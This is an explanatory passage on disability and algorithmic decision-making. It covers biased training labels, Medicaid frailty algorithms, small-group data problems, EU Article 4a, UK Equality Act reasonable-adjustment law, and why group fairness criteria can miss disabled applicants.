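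Adding data on barriers may not correct the order. Suppose that the benefits office with the mobility allowance used to make awards to 80% of claimants with a listed diagnosis and 10% of those without one, and that caseworkers paid no attention to barriers. A developer who wants to follow the social model adds a feature B, which is 1 if the claimant meets serious barriers and 0 if not. L is 1 for a listed diagnosis, as before. Training on the old awards gives:

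z = −2.20 + 3.58 × L + 0 × B

If chronic pain is on the list, the first person scores 0.80 and the second 0.10. The weight on B is zero because barriers did not affect the decisions the classifier is trained to copy. Adding more old claims would only make the developer more certain of that weight. To get a different weight, the office would need different labels, for example from assessors who visit a sample of claimants and decide their claims again, taking barriers into account.

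Hiring data have a similar defect. In *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019) imagine a deaf applicant who is the first person using a sign language interpreter to apply to an organisation. A screening model trained on data about the current workforce would have no example of an employee who works this way.

Labels can also come from professional judgements that people don't think of as decisions about disability. Newman-Griffis and colleagues give the example of physiotherapy records that group patients by the intensity of treatment that would benefit them. A model trained to predict those groups is predicting a clinician's view of treatment, even if the agency calls the result a measure of need.

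### Insurance bills as evidence of disability

The United States is about to rely on such records on a large scale in Medicaid, its public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A 2025 law requires states, by January 2027, to make some adults' cover depend on work, training, education or volunteering, typically for 80 hours a month, and to exempt people who are "medically frail". States identify frail people from diagnosis codes and the bills that doctors and hospitals submit. According to *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (Basu and Berkowitz, 2026), most states adapted their algorithms from tools for predicting deaths or spending, not for finding working-age adults who have difficulty with everyday activities.

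Basu and Berkowitz simulated the algorithms of 17 states, using survey data on 75,043 adults on Medicaid. To count as frail, a simulated person needed a condition on the state's list, a record of it in medical bills and, in some states, a doctor's certificate. Before adjustments for a state's data systems, an eligible white person in a metropolitan area had a 72% chance of having such a record and an 81% chance of obtaining the certificate, or 58% for both. For a Black person, the chances were 58% and 64%, or 37% for both. On average, the algorithms identified 31.4% of the adults who had reported a disability, ranging from 14.3% in Florida and Arizona to 45.4% in New York.

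These rates come from a simulation, not from actual bills, and the racial gap in the results partly reflects the probabilities the researchers put in. They also counted everyone who reported at least one difficulty, which is broader than the states' own criteria, so the true shortfall may be smaller. Basu and Berkowitz then tested a redesigned search of medical records, with a longer list of conditions, a lower threshold, better data sharing and no doctor's certificate. Under the simulation's assumptions, even this version identified only 45.6% of the people it was meant to find.

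Mathews, Martino and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result from real bills, for a more modest purpose, in *Use of Claims Data to Screen for Functional Limitations Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. They linked a year of bills from Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, to survey answers about seven activities, including walking, dressing and running errands. They then trained a model to predict how limited each person was. Of the people the model flagged as limited, 80% were. Nearly 63% of those it flagged did not appear as disabled in the government's data, which show only who first qualified for Medicare through disability before 65.

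The 80% figure does not measure how many people with limitations the model failed to flag. On survey data from another year, its typical error was 0.84 standard deviations, compared with about 1 for giving everyone the average score. Mathews and colleagues note that people who use little care can be missing from billing data, and that bills cannot fully capture severity. They propose the model only as a way to choose whom to survey, which seems the right use for it.

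Their survey also has a limitation under the social model, because it asked about difficulty "due to a physical, mental, or emotional condition". Someone who can't run errands because the local bus has steps must either attribute the difficulty to a condition or report none. A survey that asks people directly can therefore still miss barriers if its wording leaves no way to report them.

### Small groups in large datasets

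*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats the three problems in its title as separate kinds of data bias. Adding more disabled people to a dataset addresses under-representation, but not labels that favour people with a diagnosis or the use of bills as a proxy for need.

Under-representation is still a problem, and more data has helped with it elsewhere. Trewin, a researcher at IBM, says the company balanced the training data for its face analysis system after outside research found that such systems had much higher error rates for Black women than for white men. The disparity in IBM's system shrank roughly tenfold. Trewin expects balanced data to be harder to gather for disability because disabled people differ so much from one another.

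Guo, Kamar and colleagues warn in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) that a system may overlook small groups as outliers even when the training data include them. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, a dataset of a million records contains 100 people with it. A model that is wrong about all of them loses only 0.01 percentage points of overall accuracy, so a developer watching that figure will not notice. If the 100 people are spread evenly over four levels of severity, each level has 25, and an estimated rate near 50% for any level has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

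Ordinary data preparation can shrink these groups further. Trewin and colleagues point out that analysts often mistake extreme values from unusual people for measurement errors and delete them. Joining databases can have the same effect. If a company merges photographs with fingerprints and keeps only complete records, the merged data will exclude people without fingers.

Guo and colleagues add that one person's data may vary within a day. Someone with a tremor may gesture differently before and after taking medication, and fatigue can make a gesture system less accurate over the day. Their position paper presents such failures as hypotheses to test.

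It is also unclear what population a representative dataset should represent. In the survey behind *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability*, about 10% of adults counted as disabled under the Washington Group Short Set, a short international set of questions about functioning. Only two thirds of them also identified themselves as disabled. Adding everyone else who identified as disabled raised the figure to 21%. Under six questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey, nearly 20% counted as disabled even without adding those who identified themselves as such.

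The choice of questions affects some groups more than others. *Comparative performance of disability measures* checked the six American questions and the Washington Group questions against the definition in the Americans with Disabilities Act. The American questions captured 91% of adults with a vision disability and 80% of those with depression, anxiety or another emotional disability. The Washington Group questions captured 66% and 46% of these groups. A developer could match a dataset exactly to the Washington Group count and still have too few people with depression.

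### Reasons to withhold data, and the risk of recognition

Job applicants risk discrimination when they disclose a disability, and disabled people may have other good reasons to stay out of a dataset. Trewin describes reports that ACT, an American organisation that runs standardised tests, had passed information about applicants' disabilities to colleges and sold it to third parties. Students went to court over it. People with the most to fear from disclosing a disability are presumably the most likely to leave a question about it blank. A larger survey would not correct for this, because the missing people differ from those who answer.

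Removing names gives less protection to people with rare characteristics. Trewin and colleagues give the examples of a neighbourhood's only wheelchair user and the only person in a community who receives deliveries of colostomy bags. A combination of ordinary facts can also identify someone. In a town of 50,000 adults, about 50 have a condition that affects one in 1,000. If one in six of them is in their thirties, that leaves about eight, and if one in ten of those was born abroad, the expected number is below one. Anyone who fits the description is probably the only such person in town.

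A developer needs details such as severity, age and circumstances to describe a small group accurately, but each added detail makes the people in it easier to recognise.

### Duell-Piening's objection to representative data

In a July 2026 Verfassungsblog article on regulation, Philippa Duell-Piening draws on these difficulties to question three assumptions behind the demand for representative disability data: that more data can correct bias, that organisations can keep the data safe, and that they can collect it while respecting human rights.

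Duell-Piening observes that people use "bias" to mean at least three things: inaccurate or discriminatory AI outputs, AI repeating stereotypes, and operators trusting a computer's recommendation too readily. Representative data mainly addresses the first, and only if developers can obtain it, which she doubts they can for some small groups.

On safety, she cites research showing that outsiders can sometimes extract or infer personal data from a trained model, and argues that rare information is more exposed. Linking a few characteristics, such as migration background, sexual orientation and disability, may identify a person even after a company has removed direct identifiers.

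Her third point is that seeking complete data can undermine consent, because it gives an organisation a motive to make people hand over their data, for instance by demanding irrelevant information in return for an essential service. The UN disability convention protects individual autonomy and obliges states to consult disabled people, and Duell-Piening concludes that people should keep the right not to disclose. If they do, no dataset will ever be complete. That makes it harder to argue that the data are necessary, because an intrusion can hardly be necessary for a purpose it does not achieve.

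The argument is strong against any plan to train a system on disability records until it works for everybody. It is weaker against more limited uses, because finding a barrier takes far fewer people than describing a population. Suppose a badly designed online test stops 30% of screen reader users. If ten screen reader users try it, the chance that it stops none of them is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The firm needs ten willing, paid testers and does not have to store any applicant's diagnosis. Trewin and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, using cases that developers work out with people whose data look unusual.

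Testers are less useful when the harm lies in how a model weighs thousands of past careers or claims. To discover that the model marks down people with employment gaps, and that many of them are disabled, someone needs to know which real applicants are disabled. This is the main case for collecting data on disability. Trewin and colleagues explain that a system can still detect disability when the file omits it, because a preference for large type may reveal a visual impairment and the use of captions may reveal deafness. The omission does, however, prevent the organisation from checking how the system treats disabled people. They also warn that if disabled people stay out of the data, organisations will make important decisions without regard to their needs.

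### Collection under disabled people's control

Duell-Piening objects partly to who holds the data, and some projects try to change that. Trewin and colleagues describe data co-operatives, whose members would jointly govern the data they produce and share any profit. They also describe a proposed international standard that would let people state which data they will release, to whom, for what purpose and for how long.

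For *Terms of Care* (2026), Choksi, Huda and colleagues worked with three advocacy organisations for people with dwarfism or vision impairments. Each organisation was assembling 400 annotated photographs that could help image generators portray its members better. The organisations wanted other people to use the pictures but reasonably feared abuse. People had already used image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content. The researchers gave the organisations a modular licence, based on Creative Commons licences, with clauses that each could adapt to permit some uses, exclude certain sectors or require respectful representation.

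The licences made the organisations' wishes explicit, but worries about monitoring and enforcement remained. The project also dealt with photographs that an organisation could select one by one. A benefits file contains much more private material, and a claimant who needs the money is in a poor position to negotiate a licence.

### What EU law now allows

EU law gives stricter protection than other personal data receives to special category data, which includes health information and therefore most records of disability. The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring and benefits tools, process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves this permission into a new Article 4a and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems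 and models. Legislators adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and a guide from the Slovenian regulator, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives 27 July as the date it enters into force.

Article 4a permits the processing only where it is "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. An organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
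- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
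- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have sufficed.

Duell-Piening's article, published on 17 July, still describes Article 4a as a proposal. The EU's data protection bodies asked for the disputed strict standard in January 2026, according to the National Law Review, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the final agreement as reinstating it. The adopted text therefore answers part of her objection by requiring an organisation to explain in writing why it needs the data. Her worry about scale remains, because many more organisations may now rely on the permission. Her article also discusses changes to the legal definition of personal data, but those belong to a separate proposal, which Addleshaw Goddard (2026) described in July as still going through the EU's legislative process.

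Two of the conditions make it harder to test for disability bias. An employer with five deaf applicants a year has too few for a test, and the ban on access by other parties appears to prevent it from pooling records with other employers. The duty to delete the data makes it harder to check again later. Barriers change when a firm redesigns its software or moves offices, so a system that treated disabled applicants fairly last year may not do so now. To find out, the firm would have to ask a new group of people for the same sensitive information.

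Article 4a does not require the newly included organisations to look for bias. Its permission covers only detecting and correcting bias, and separate limits apply to using disability as an input when deciding about an individual. An employer could use this permission to learn that deaf applicants do badly in its recorded video interviews, but it would still have to examine the interviews to find out whether the cause was missing captions, a scoring model that relies on tone of voice, or something else.

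## What judgements does disability law ask for?

If deaf applicants do badly in an employer's video interviews because the videos have no captions, UK law may require the employer to make adjustments. How much it has to do depends on the applicant, the interview and the employer's resources. Judges decide such questions case by case, and they can answer only some of them from a record of the applicant's impairment.

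The main UK statute is the *Equality Act 2010*, which covers work, services, public functions, housing and education. A disabled person who brings a claim under it usually has to show that they meet the legal definition of disability, and then that an organisation failed in a duty towards them.

### Who counts as disabled

Under section 6 of the Equality Act 2010, a person is disabled if a physical or mental impairment makes it harder for them to do normal day-to-day activities, and this effect is both "substantial" and "long-term". The regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), explains the two quoted terms in *Equality Act 2010: Draft Code of Practice* (2026). A substantial effect is one that is more than minor or trivial. A long-term effect is one that has lasted at least 12 months, or is likely to last that long or for the rest of the person's life.

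Software could make some of these judgements from a medical file. Cancer, HIV infection and multiple sclerosis count as disabilities from the point of diagnosis, and so do some sight impairments. For most other conditions, the file alone is not enough. If an employer rejects an applicant whose back injury is three months old, a tribunal must decide whether the injury was likely to last 12 months, judging by the facts on the day of the rejection. A later entry showing that the injury lasted two years doesn't prove that this was likely on that day.

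The effect on daily activities is harder still to judge. According to the EHRC, the assessor should focus on what the person cannot do, or can do only with difficulty, and not balance this against what they can do. A points system that let strengths cancel out weaknesses would apply the wrong test. The assessor must also ignore the benefits of treatment, apart from glasses and contact lenses. A man who manages his depression with medication and counselling still counts as disabled if the depression would probably have a substantial effect without them. His file describes his condition with treatment, so someone has to estimate how he would be without it.

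Even "normal day-to-day activities" is hard to reduce to a list. The government's *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) describe a warehouse worker who can no longer lift heavy stock because of a heart condition. The government does not consider this a normal day-to-day activity, but it considers the man probably disabled because he also can't carry everyday objects such as chairs. Binns and Kirkham, however, list a back condition that limited a worker's ability to lift heavy objects at work among the conditions that judges have accepted as disabilities. A developer who used the government's example to write a rule that heavy lifting at work never counts could therefore get such a case wrong.

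Binns and Kirkham cite a figure of about 18% for the share of working-age people in the UK who are disabled under this definition. They note that the UN disability convention relies less on the medical model. Section 6 attributes the difficulty to the impairment and does not mention barriers, whereas the convention mentions both. Under section 6, a wheelchair user is equally disabled in an office with a lift and in one with only stairs. The difference matters only when a tribunal considers the employer's duties.

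### Disadvantage and reasonable steps

Section 20 of the Act sets out the duty to make reasonable adjustments, which US and UN texts call reasonable accommodation. It applies when a disabled person faces a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled, and it requires the organisation to take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage. The disadvantage may come from a "provision, criterion or practice", which covers both formal rules and informal habits. It may also come from a physical feature such as stairs, or from the lack of an aid or service such as an interpreter. The organisation generally cannot charge the disabled person for the adjustment.

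A time limit in an online recruitment test is one such practice. To decide whether the limit puts an applicant who uses a screen reader at a substantial disadvantage, someone has to know how the test page works with that software and how long the applicant would have taken otherwise. The firm's log of finishing times provides only part of this information.

The organisation has to find a solution, and a disabled person does not have to know what would help. In *Making sure an adjustment is effective for an employee* (2019), the EHRC advises employers to work out the problems and possible solutions with the worker, but says they must still consider adjustments if the worker has none to suggest. If a dispute reaches a tribunal, however, the employee has to identify adjustments they think would have been reasonable, according to Forbes Solicitors' *Reasonable adjustments*. The employer then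 has to show that these would probably not have worked or were impracticable.

Whether a step is reasonable is an objective question, so an employer's sincere belief that it did enough is no defence. Brightmine's *Reasonable adjustments for disabilities* lists factors from the EHRC's employment code, including how effective and practicable the step would be, its cost, the disruption it would cause, the employer's resources and any outside help with the cost. Someone designing software might try to combine them in a formula:

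make the adjustment if p × B > C

Here p is the chance that the adjustment works, B is the value of removing the disadvantage, and C is the cost to this employer. The law gives no figure for B, and there is no standard value for being able to compete for a job. C depends on the employer, since £5,000 may be trivial for a bank and serious for a café.

The law also sets no minimum for p, the probability that an adjustment will work. Binns and Kirkham cite a ruling that an adjustment can be reasonable if there is "just a prospect" that it will succeed. In *Rentokil Initial UK Ltd v M Miller*, heard in 2024, an appeal tribunal held that a trial period in a new role can be a reasonable adjustment for an employee who would otherwise lose their job. Success in the trial need not be likely to any particular degree. A program that recommended only adjustments with at least a 50% chance of working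 could reject a cheap adjustment with a 30% chance, even if the law required the employer to try it.

The objective test can also work against disabled people. Binns and Kirkham point out that the organisation chooses how to remove the disadvantage, and that judges have accepted moving an employee to another job against their will. Because the test is whether the disadvantage has gone, an organisation can comply by accident, and a log showing that managers followed the correct procedure would not prove compliance.

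### Employers can wait, but services must plan ahead

The duty starts earlier for services than for employment. An employer owes it to an "interested disabled person", such as an applicant or employee. Blake Morgan's *When do employers have to make reasonable adjustments* explains that the duty applies only if the employer knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, about both the disability and the likely disadvantage. Service providers and public bodies owe the duty to "disabled persons generally", so they must anticipate disabled people's needs before any particular person turns up.

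A benefits office that moves its claim form online should consider blind claimants before the launch. A firm that buys an online recruitment test can wait until it knows, or ought to know, that an applicant needs an adjustment. An applicant who leaves the disability question blank for fear of discrimination may therefore lose the right to extra time. The applicant could still allege indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everybody puts a particular group at a disadvantage without good justification. Binns and Kirkham explain that such a claim does not depend on the employer's knowledge. The applicant may use statistics to compare groups and does not have to explain why the rule causes the disadvantage.

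Data about a population are more useful for the anticipatory duty than for the individual one. The government's Explanatory Notes give the example of a utility company that knows many of its customers have a sight impairment. It does not need their names to decide that it should offer large-print bills. Population data have limits even for the anticipatory duty. In another official example, a conference organiser expects people with hearing impairments to attend, but chooses interpreters, live captioning and an induction loop only after asking them what they need.

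Service providers do not have to change the basic nature of what they offer. A restaurant does not have to start a takeaway service, even if that is the only way a particular person could get its food. Binns and Kirkham infer that a company whose service intrinsically depends on AI would probably not have to provide an alternative that does not use AI.

### Unfavourable treatment for a consequence of disability

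Employers and service providers more often react to something that follows from a disability, such as sick leave or slow work, than openly penalise someone for the disability itself. Under section 15 of the Equality Act 2010, it is discrimination to treat a disabled person unfavourably because of "something arising in consequence of" their disability, unless the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. An organisation also has a defence if it did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know.

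Parliament added section 15 because of *London Borough of Lewisham v Malcolm* (2008), a case about a council tenant with schizophrenia who faced eviction for subletting his flat. The House of Lords compared him with a tenant who had sublet but was not disabled. The council would have evicted that tenant too, so the Lords found no discrimination. According to the Explanatory Notes, the judgment left disabled people with less protection than the earlier law had intended. Section 15 does not require this comparison with a person who is not disabled.

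Suppose a company's software deducts a point for each day an employee is absent. Two employees have each missed 20 days, one for unauthorised holidays and the other for disability treatment. The software treats them identically, which would have satisfied the comparison in *Malcolm*. Under section 15, if the company knows about the second employee's disability and penalises them for a low score, it has to justify the penalty. The attendance record alone cannot show whether a penalty needs justifying.

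The link between the disability and the treatment can be loose. Binns and Kirkham explain that a consequence of the disability need only have had a "more than trivial" influence on the treatment, and that the employer need not know the consequence arose from the disability. They cite a wheelchair user who was dismissed for racist remarks. He argued that he had been angry because his employer had failed to make reasonable adjustments, and an appeal tribunal sided with him. A disciplinary file might well record the remarks but not the reason for his anger.

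### Archibald v Fife Council

The Equality Act 2010 allows organisations to treat disabled people more favourably than others. In *Archibald v Fife Council* (2004), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that employers sometimes have to do so. It was applying the Disability Discrimination Act 1995, which the 2010 Act replaced.

Susan Archibald started work as a road sweeper for Fife Council in Scotland in 1997. In April 1999, a rare complication of minor surgery left her virtually unable to walk. She was willing to do sedentary work. According to a summary of the case, *Archibald v. Fife Council*, the council trained her for office work and found her "more than capable" of it. She then applied for over 100 posts within the council.

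All of these posts were slightly above her old grade, and council policy required competitive interviews for anyone moving to a higher grade. The council shortlisted her automatically, but she got none of the jobs. She thought the interviewers could not see past her background as a road sweeper. The council dismissed her in March 2001.

No change to the sweeping job would have enabled her to do it. The adjustment in dispute was a transfer to a suitable office job without a competitive interview. The employment tribunal rejected her claim because the 1995 Act contained a clause saying that employers did not have to treat disabled people more favourably than others. Two appeals failed before the case reached the Lords.

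The Lords pointed out that this clause was subject to the duty to make adjustments. If the duty required more favourable treatment, the employer had to provide it, which could include moving someone to a higher grade without an interview. Lady Hale wrote that the law "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment". Lord Hope added that making adjustments "is not an end in itself", because the aim is that the disabled person should no longer be at a substantial disadvantage. The Lords sent the case back to the tribunal to decide whether it would have been reasonable in the circumstances for Fife Council to transfer her.

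The council's files could have answered some of the legal questions, but not all of them.

| Question | What the files could show | What somebody had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did she have an impairment? | The surgery and its complication | Very little |
| Was the effect substantial and long-term? | She had been virtually unable to walk for nearly two years | Very little by 2001; in May 1999 it would have taken a forecast |
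| Was she at a substantial disadvantage? | The fitness needed for sweeping, the interview policy, her unsuccessful applications | Whom to compare her with |
| Was there a reasonable step that the council had not taken? | Vacancies, grades, her training results | Whether to waive the interviews, despite the council's interest in appointing the best candidate |

The choice of comparison made a great difference. Compared with the other candidates for office posts, Archibald had simply lost a series of competitions. Lord Hope compared her with council employees who did not risk dismissal for being unable, because of a disability, to do their jobs. On that comparison, her disability had put her job at risk, and a transfer would have removed the risk.

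If the council had replaced its interviewers with software that ranked all candidates perfectly on merit, Archibald could still have come second 100 times. The tribunal had to consider whether the council should have made her compete at all, and a more accurate ranking would not have helped it decide.

### European and American definitions

EU law includes barriers in its definition of disability. In *HK Danmark* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "disability" in the directive on equal treatment at work to mean a long-term limitation that results from an impairment and that, in interaction with various barriers, may hinder someone from participating fully in working life on an equal basis with other workers. The wording follows the UN convention, which the EU had joined.

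The case concerned two women in Denmark, one with back pain and the other with a whiplash injury, whose employers had dismissed them after long absences. Danish law let employers give only one month's notice to someone who had taken 120 days of paid sick leave in the previous 12 months. A payroll program could apply that rule automatically. But the court held that the shorter notice was unlawful if the worker had been absent because the employer had failed to make a reasonable accommodation, such as reduced hours. If a disabled worker's absences were linked to the disability in some other way, national judges had to decide whether the rule was justified. In both situations, someone had to find out why the worker had been absent.

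The European definition is closer to the social model than section 6 is, though it still requires a lasting impairment. It is also harder to apply from a medical file, because whether someone is disabled depends partly on their workplace. Workers could therefore lose legal protection once their employer had removed the barriers. The words "may hinder" help to prevent this, since a barrier could return.

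American courts once took account of glasses and medication when deciding whether someone was disabled. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), very short-sighted twin sisters had applied to become airline pilots. They had normal vision with glasses, but the airline rejected them because their eyesight without glasses fell below its minimum standard. They sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which covers people whose impairment substantially limits a major life activity. The Supreme Court ruled that judges had to consider how well the sisters could see with their glasses on, so they were not disabled under the Act. On the same day, it applied the same rule to a mechanic on medication for high blood pressure. An employer could therefore reject someone for an impairment that a court considered too mild to count as a disability.

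Congress reversed the rule in the ADA Amendments Act of 2008. Judges must now disregard the benefits of medication, hearing aids, artificial limbs and similar measures. Ordinary glasses and contact lenses are an exception, as in Britain, so the sisters' eyesight would probably still not qualify them as disabled. But the Act requires employers to justify any standard based on uncorrected vision.

The *Sutton* rule would have been easier to automate, because a clinic can measure how well someone functions with their usual aids and medication, while the 2008 rule requires an estimate of how they would function without them. But Congress also declared that the question of who is disabled "should not demand extensive analysis" and that courts should concentrate on whether organisations had met their obligations. UPIAS had objected to individual assessment for a similar reason.

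### The case for and against open standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as the 120 days in Denmark, and open standards, such as "reasonable steps". The main argument for standards is that they can fit an individual case. A legislator listing adjustments in 1995 might have thought of ramps and large print, but probably not of excusing a road sweeper from job interviews. Disabled people's circumstances vary so much that any list would leave many people out.

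In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) defend this flexibility in EU discrimination law generally. They argue that European legislation avoids fixed statistical thresholds so that judges can consider the type of harm, the group affected and the history of discrimination in a particular country. They conclude that software may be unable to apply the law by itself, because a developer who chose a threshold would be making a decision that belongs to a judge.

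Wachter and colleagues also acknowledge the drawbacks. Courts have used contradictory tests, and the level of protection varies across Europe. Organisations can exploit the uncertainty by picking whichever measure of fairness makes their system look best. People may never make a claim because they don't realise that an algorithm has put them at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore want courts to receive the same kinds of statistical evidence in every case, while judges remain free to interpret it.

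The Equality Act contains a few rules alongside its standards. Someone newly diagnosed with multiple sclerosis does not have to prove how it affects their daily life, but someone with a poorly understood condition that causes the same fatigue may need medical reports and a hearing. The rule is quicker and cheaper to apply, but it helps only people whose condition Parliament included.

Enforcement is the most serious practical weakness. According to Binns and Kirkham, disabled people usually have to bring their own legal proceedings, often without a lawyer. In an employment tribunal, each side normally pays its own costs. Someone who sues a service provider usually does so in the county court and may have to pay the other side's costs if they lose. Courts and tribunals have also failed to make adjustments for disabled people who appear before them. Binns and Kirkham conclude that in practice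 only a minority of disabled people can use the law, and only with great persistence.

The anticipatory duty has the same problem, because often nobody checks whether an organisation has planned ahead until it has excluded someone. According to *The Anticipatory Reasonable Adjustment Duty*, two parliamentary committees found widespread failures to implement the duty, largely because people did not know about it or understand it. The EHRC's new services code may make the duty better understood. It took effect on 5 August 2026, according to Business Wales' *Services Code of Practice comes into force*. Courts must take the code into account where it is relevant, but it creates no new obligations, and disabled people still have to sue.

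More precise rules would make breaches easier for regulators and the people affected to spot. They would not solve this on their own, because a rule also goes unenforced if the only person who can act on it cannot afford to. Binns and Kirkham look for part of the remedy in data protection law, which gives people rights over how organisations use their personal data.

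## Why can a system pass fairness tests and still fail disabled people?

Software developers usually check a decision system for discrimination by comparing its results across groups. They choose a fairness criterion, a statistical condition the results must meet, such as equal selection rates for men and women. An employer can meet several of the best-known criteria at once and still turn away every applicant with a particular impairment.

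### Four fairness criteria

Let S be 1 if an employer selects a job applicant and 0 if not. Let Y be 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if the applicant is disabled and 0 if not. Three common criteria compare the groups:

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or group fairness, requires equal selection rates: P(S = 1 | A = 1) = P(S = 1 | A = 0).
- Equalised odds requires qualified applicants to have the same chance of selection in both groups, and unqualified applicants likewise: P(S = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(S = 1 | Y = y, A = 0), for y = 1 and y = 0.
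- Predictive parity requires the people selected from each group to be equally likely to be qualified: P(Y = 1 | S = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1, A = 0).

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. If s(x) is the score of an applicant with record x, and d(x, x′) measures how much two applicants differ in what matters for the job, it requires:

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

The formula requires that applicants who are alike in the relevant respects get similar scores. Someone still has to decide which respects are relevant, because the formula works with any measure of similarity, d.

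The group criteria often conflict. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, T the selection rate among its qualified members and F the rate among its unqualified members, then the share of selected people who are qualified is pT / (pT + (1 − p)F). Suppose T is 50% and F is 10% in both groups, so that equalised odds holds. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second are qualified, then 77% of those selected from the first group are qualified, compared with 56% from the second, so predictive parity fails. The overall selection rates are 26% and 18%, so demographic parity fails too. In *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations that they cannot satisfy every measure at once and should choose according to the context and the law.

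### A thousand applicants

Sometimes the conflict does not arise. An employer has 1,000 applicants and selects 200 of them, using software that scores recorded video interviews.

| Group | Applicants | Qualified | Selected | Selected and qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | 900 | 360 | 180 | 180 |
| Disabled | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

All three group criteria hold exactly. The employer selects 20% of each group. In each group, it selects half of the qualified applicants and none of the unqualified ones, so everyone it selects is qualified.

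Ten of the disabled applicants have speech impairments, and four of those ten are qualified. The employer selects none of the ten. The other 90 disabled applicants include 36 qualified people and all 20 who are selected, so their selection rate is 22%, slightly above the rate for non-disabled applicants. A test that compares only disabled and non-disabled applicants can use only the total for each group, and in the disabled total the higher rate among the 90 offsets the ten rejections.

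An analyst could give applicants with speech impairments a group of their own, but ten people are too few to prove bias. If each of them had the same 20% chance of selection as everybody else, there would still be about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that the employer selected none of them. If the analyst counts only the four qualified applicants, each with a 50% chance, the figure is about 6% (0.5^4). Statisticians conventionally look for a figure below 5%, and an analyst who checks many small groups needs a stricter threshold. If the 100 disabled applicants fell into ten groups of ten and everyone had a 20% chance, there would be about a 68% chance that at least one group had no successes.

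The employer could equalise the rates anyway by selecting two qualified applicants from the ten. All three criteria would then hold for this group as well. But the employer would have to choose the two by their video scores, which are the only ranking it has. Suppose the pass mark is 75 and the software deducts points for pauses. One applicant would have scored 80 but loses 20 points because of a severe stammer, and another would have scored 70 but loses 5 because of a mild one. Their scores are 60 and 65. If the employer adds back the average loss of 12.5, the scores become 72.5 and 77.5, and only the weaker candidate passes.

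Equal rates also don't show what went wrong. If the software treats pauses as a sign of a poor answer, a written interview could help. If the recording stops after two minutes, the applicants may only need more time. Or the four qualified applicants may have been unlucky. The group criteria use only the counts, which are the same in each case. To find out whether a written interview would remove the barrier, the employer has to try one, or at least examine how the video interview works.

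### Qualified for which workplace?

The label Y is also a problem because whether someone is qualified can depend on the workplace. Suppose another 20 of the disabled applicants could do the job well with an adjustment, such as an interpreter or software that works with a screen reader. They are labelled unqualified in the table. If the employer counts them as qualified instead, it has selected 20 of 60 qualified disabled applicants, or 33%, compared with 50% of qualified non-disabled applicants. Equalised odds now fails, although the employer's decisions have not changed.

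With the original label, the rejection of those 20 people counts as correct. Equalised odds and predictive parity depend on Y, so they carry over whatever assumptions about disability and adjustments went into it. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use Y, but it also does not measure whether the people selected can do the job.

### Trewin on groups and individuals

Trewin's 2018 paper illustrates similar criteria with an example in which far fewer people succeed. An employer has 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, and an AI system shortlists 20 using CVs, application letters and an online test. Demographic parity requires one disabled person on the shortlist. Five of the 50 use a screen reader or magnifier, and the test is not fully accessible, so it takes them longer and the system excludes them. The employer can still achieve parity by shortlisting one of the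 other 45 disabled applicants.

Nobody would notice the exclusion from the results. Even without discrimination, each applicant has only a 2% chance of being shortlisted, so there is a 90% chance (0.98^5) that none of the five is. With five such applicants in every round, it would take about 30 rounds with none shortlisted before the probability of that happening without discrimination fell below 5%.

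Removing disability from the data, called "fairness through unawareness", would not help the five applicants, because the system excludes them for being slow and has no record of why they are slow. Trewin also finds three difficulties with testing for group fairness. First, the tests need information that applicants often withhold and that American employers are not allowed to ask for. Second, combined figures can hide discrimination against a smaller group, but testing every group is impractical. Third, requiring equal rates does not allow for real differences between groups.

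Individual fairness has an advantage here because an employer can compare any applicant with similar ones without knowing who is disabled. Trewin suggests that developers prepare test cases representing a broad range of disabled people and check how a system treats them. But the result depends on d, the measure used to compare applicants. Two applicants might have the same experience and give the same answers, but one takes nine minutes longer because of a badly labelled web page. If d includes the time taken, they count as different, and the slower one can get a lower score without the system failing the test. The same score would fail the test if d left out time, because the applicants would then count as alike. Trewin warns that features affected by disability can easily bias the measure in this way. A developer therefore has to know which recorded facts reflect a barrier before the test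 can detect one.

The formula itself is also limited because it caps the difference in scores between similar people but never requires an employer to treat anyone differently. A system that gave all 1,000 applicants the same score would satisfy it. An adjustment, such as a written interview for one applicant, is different treatment, so the employer has to choose to make it.

Trewin follows the UN disability convention in defining disability as a mismatch between a person's needs and the available infrastructure, not as an attribute of the person. The group criteria don't fit this definition well because they require a value of the protected attribute A for every applicant, and that value stays the same whether the interview is by video or in writing.

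### Binns and Kirkham's argument

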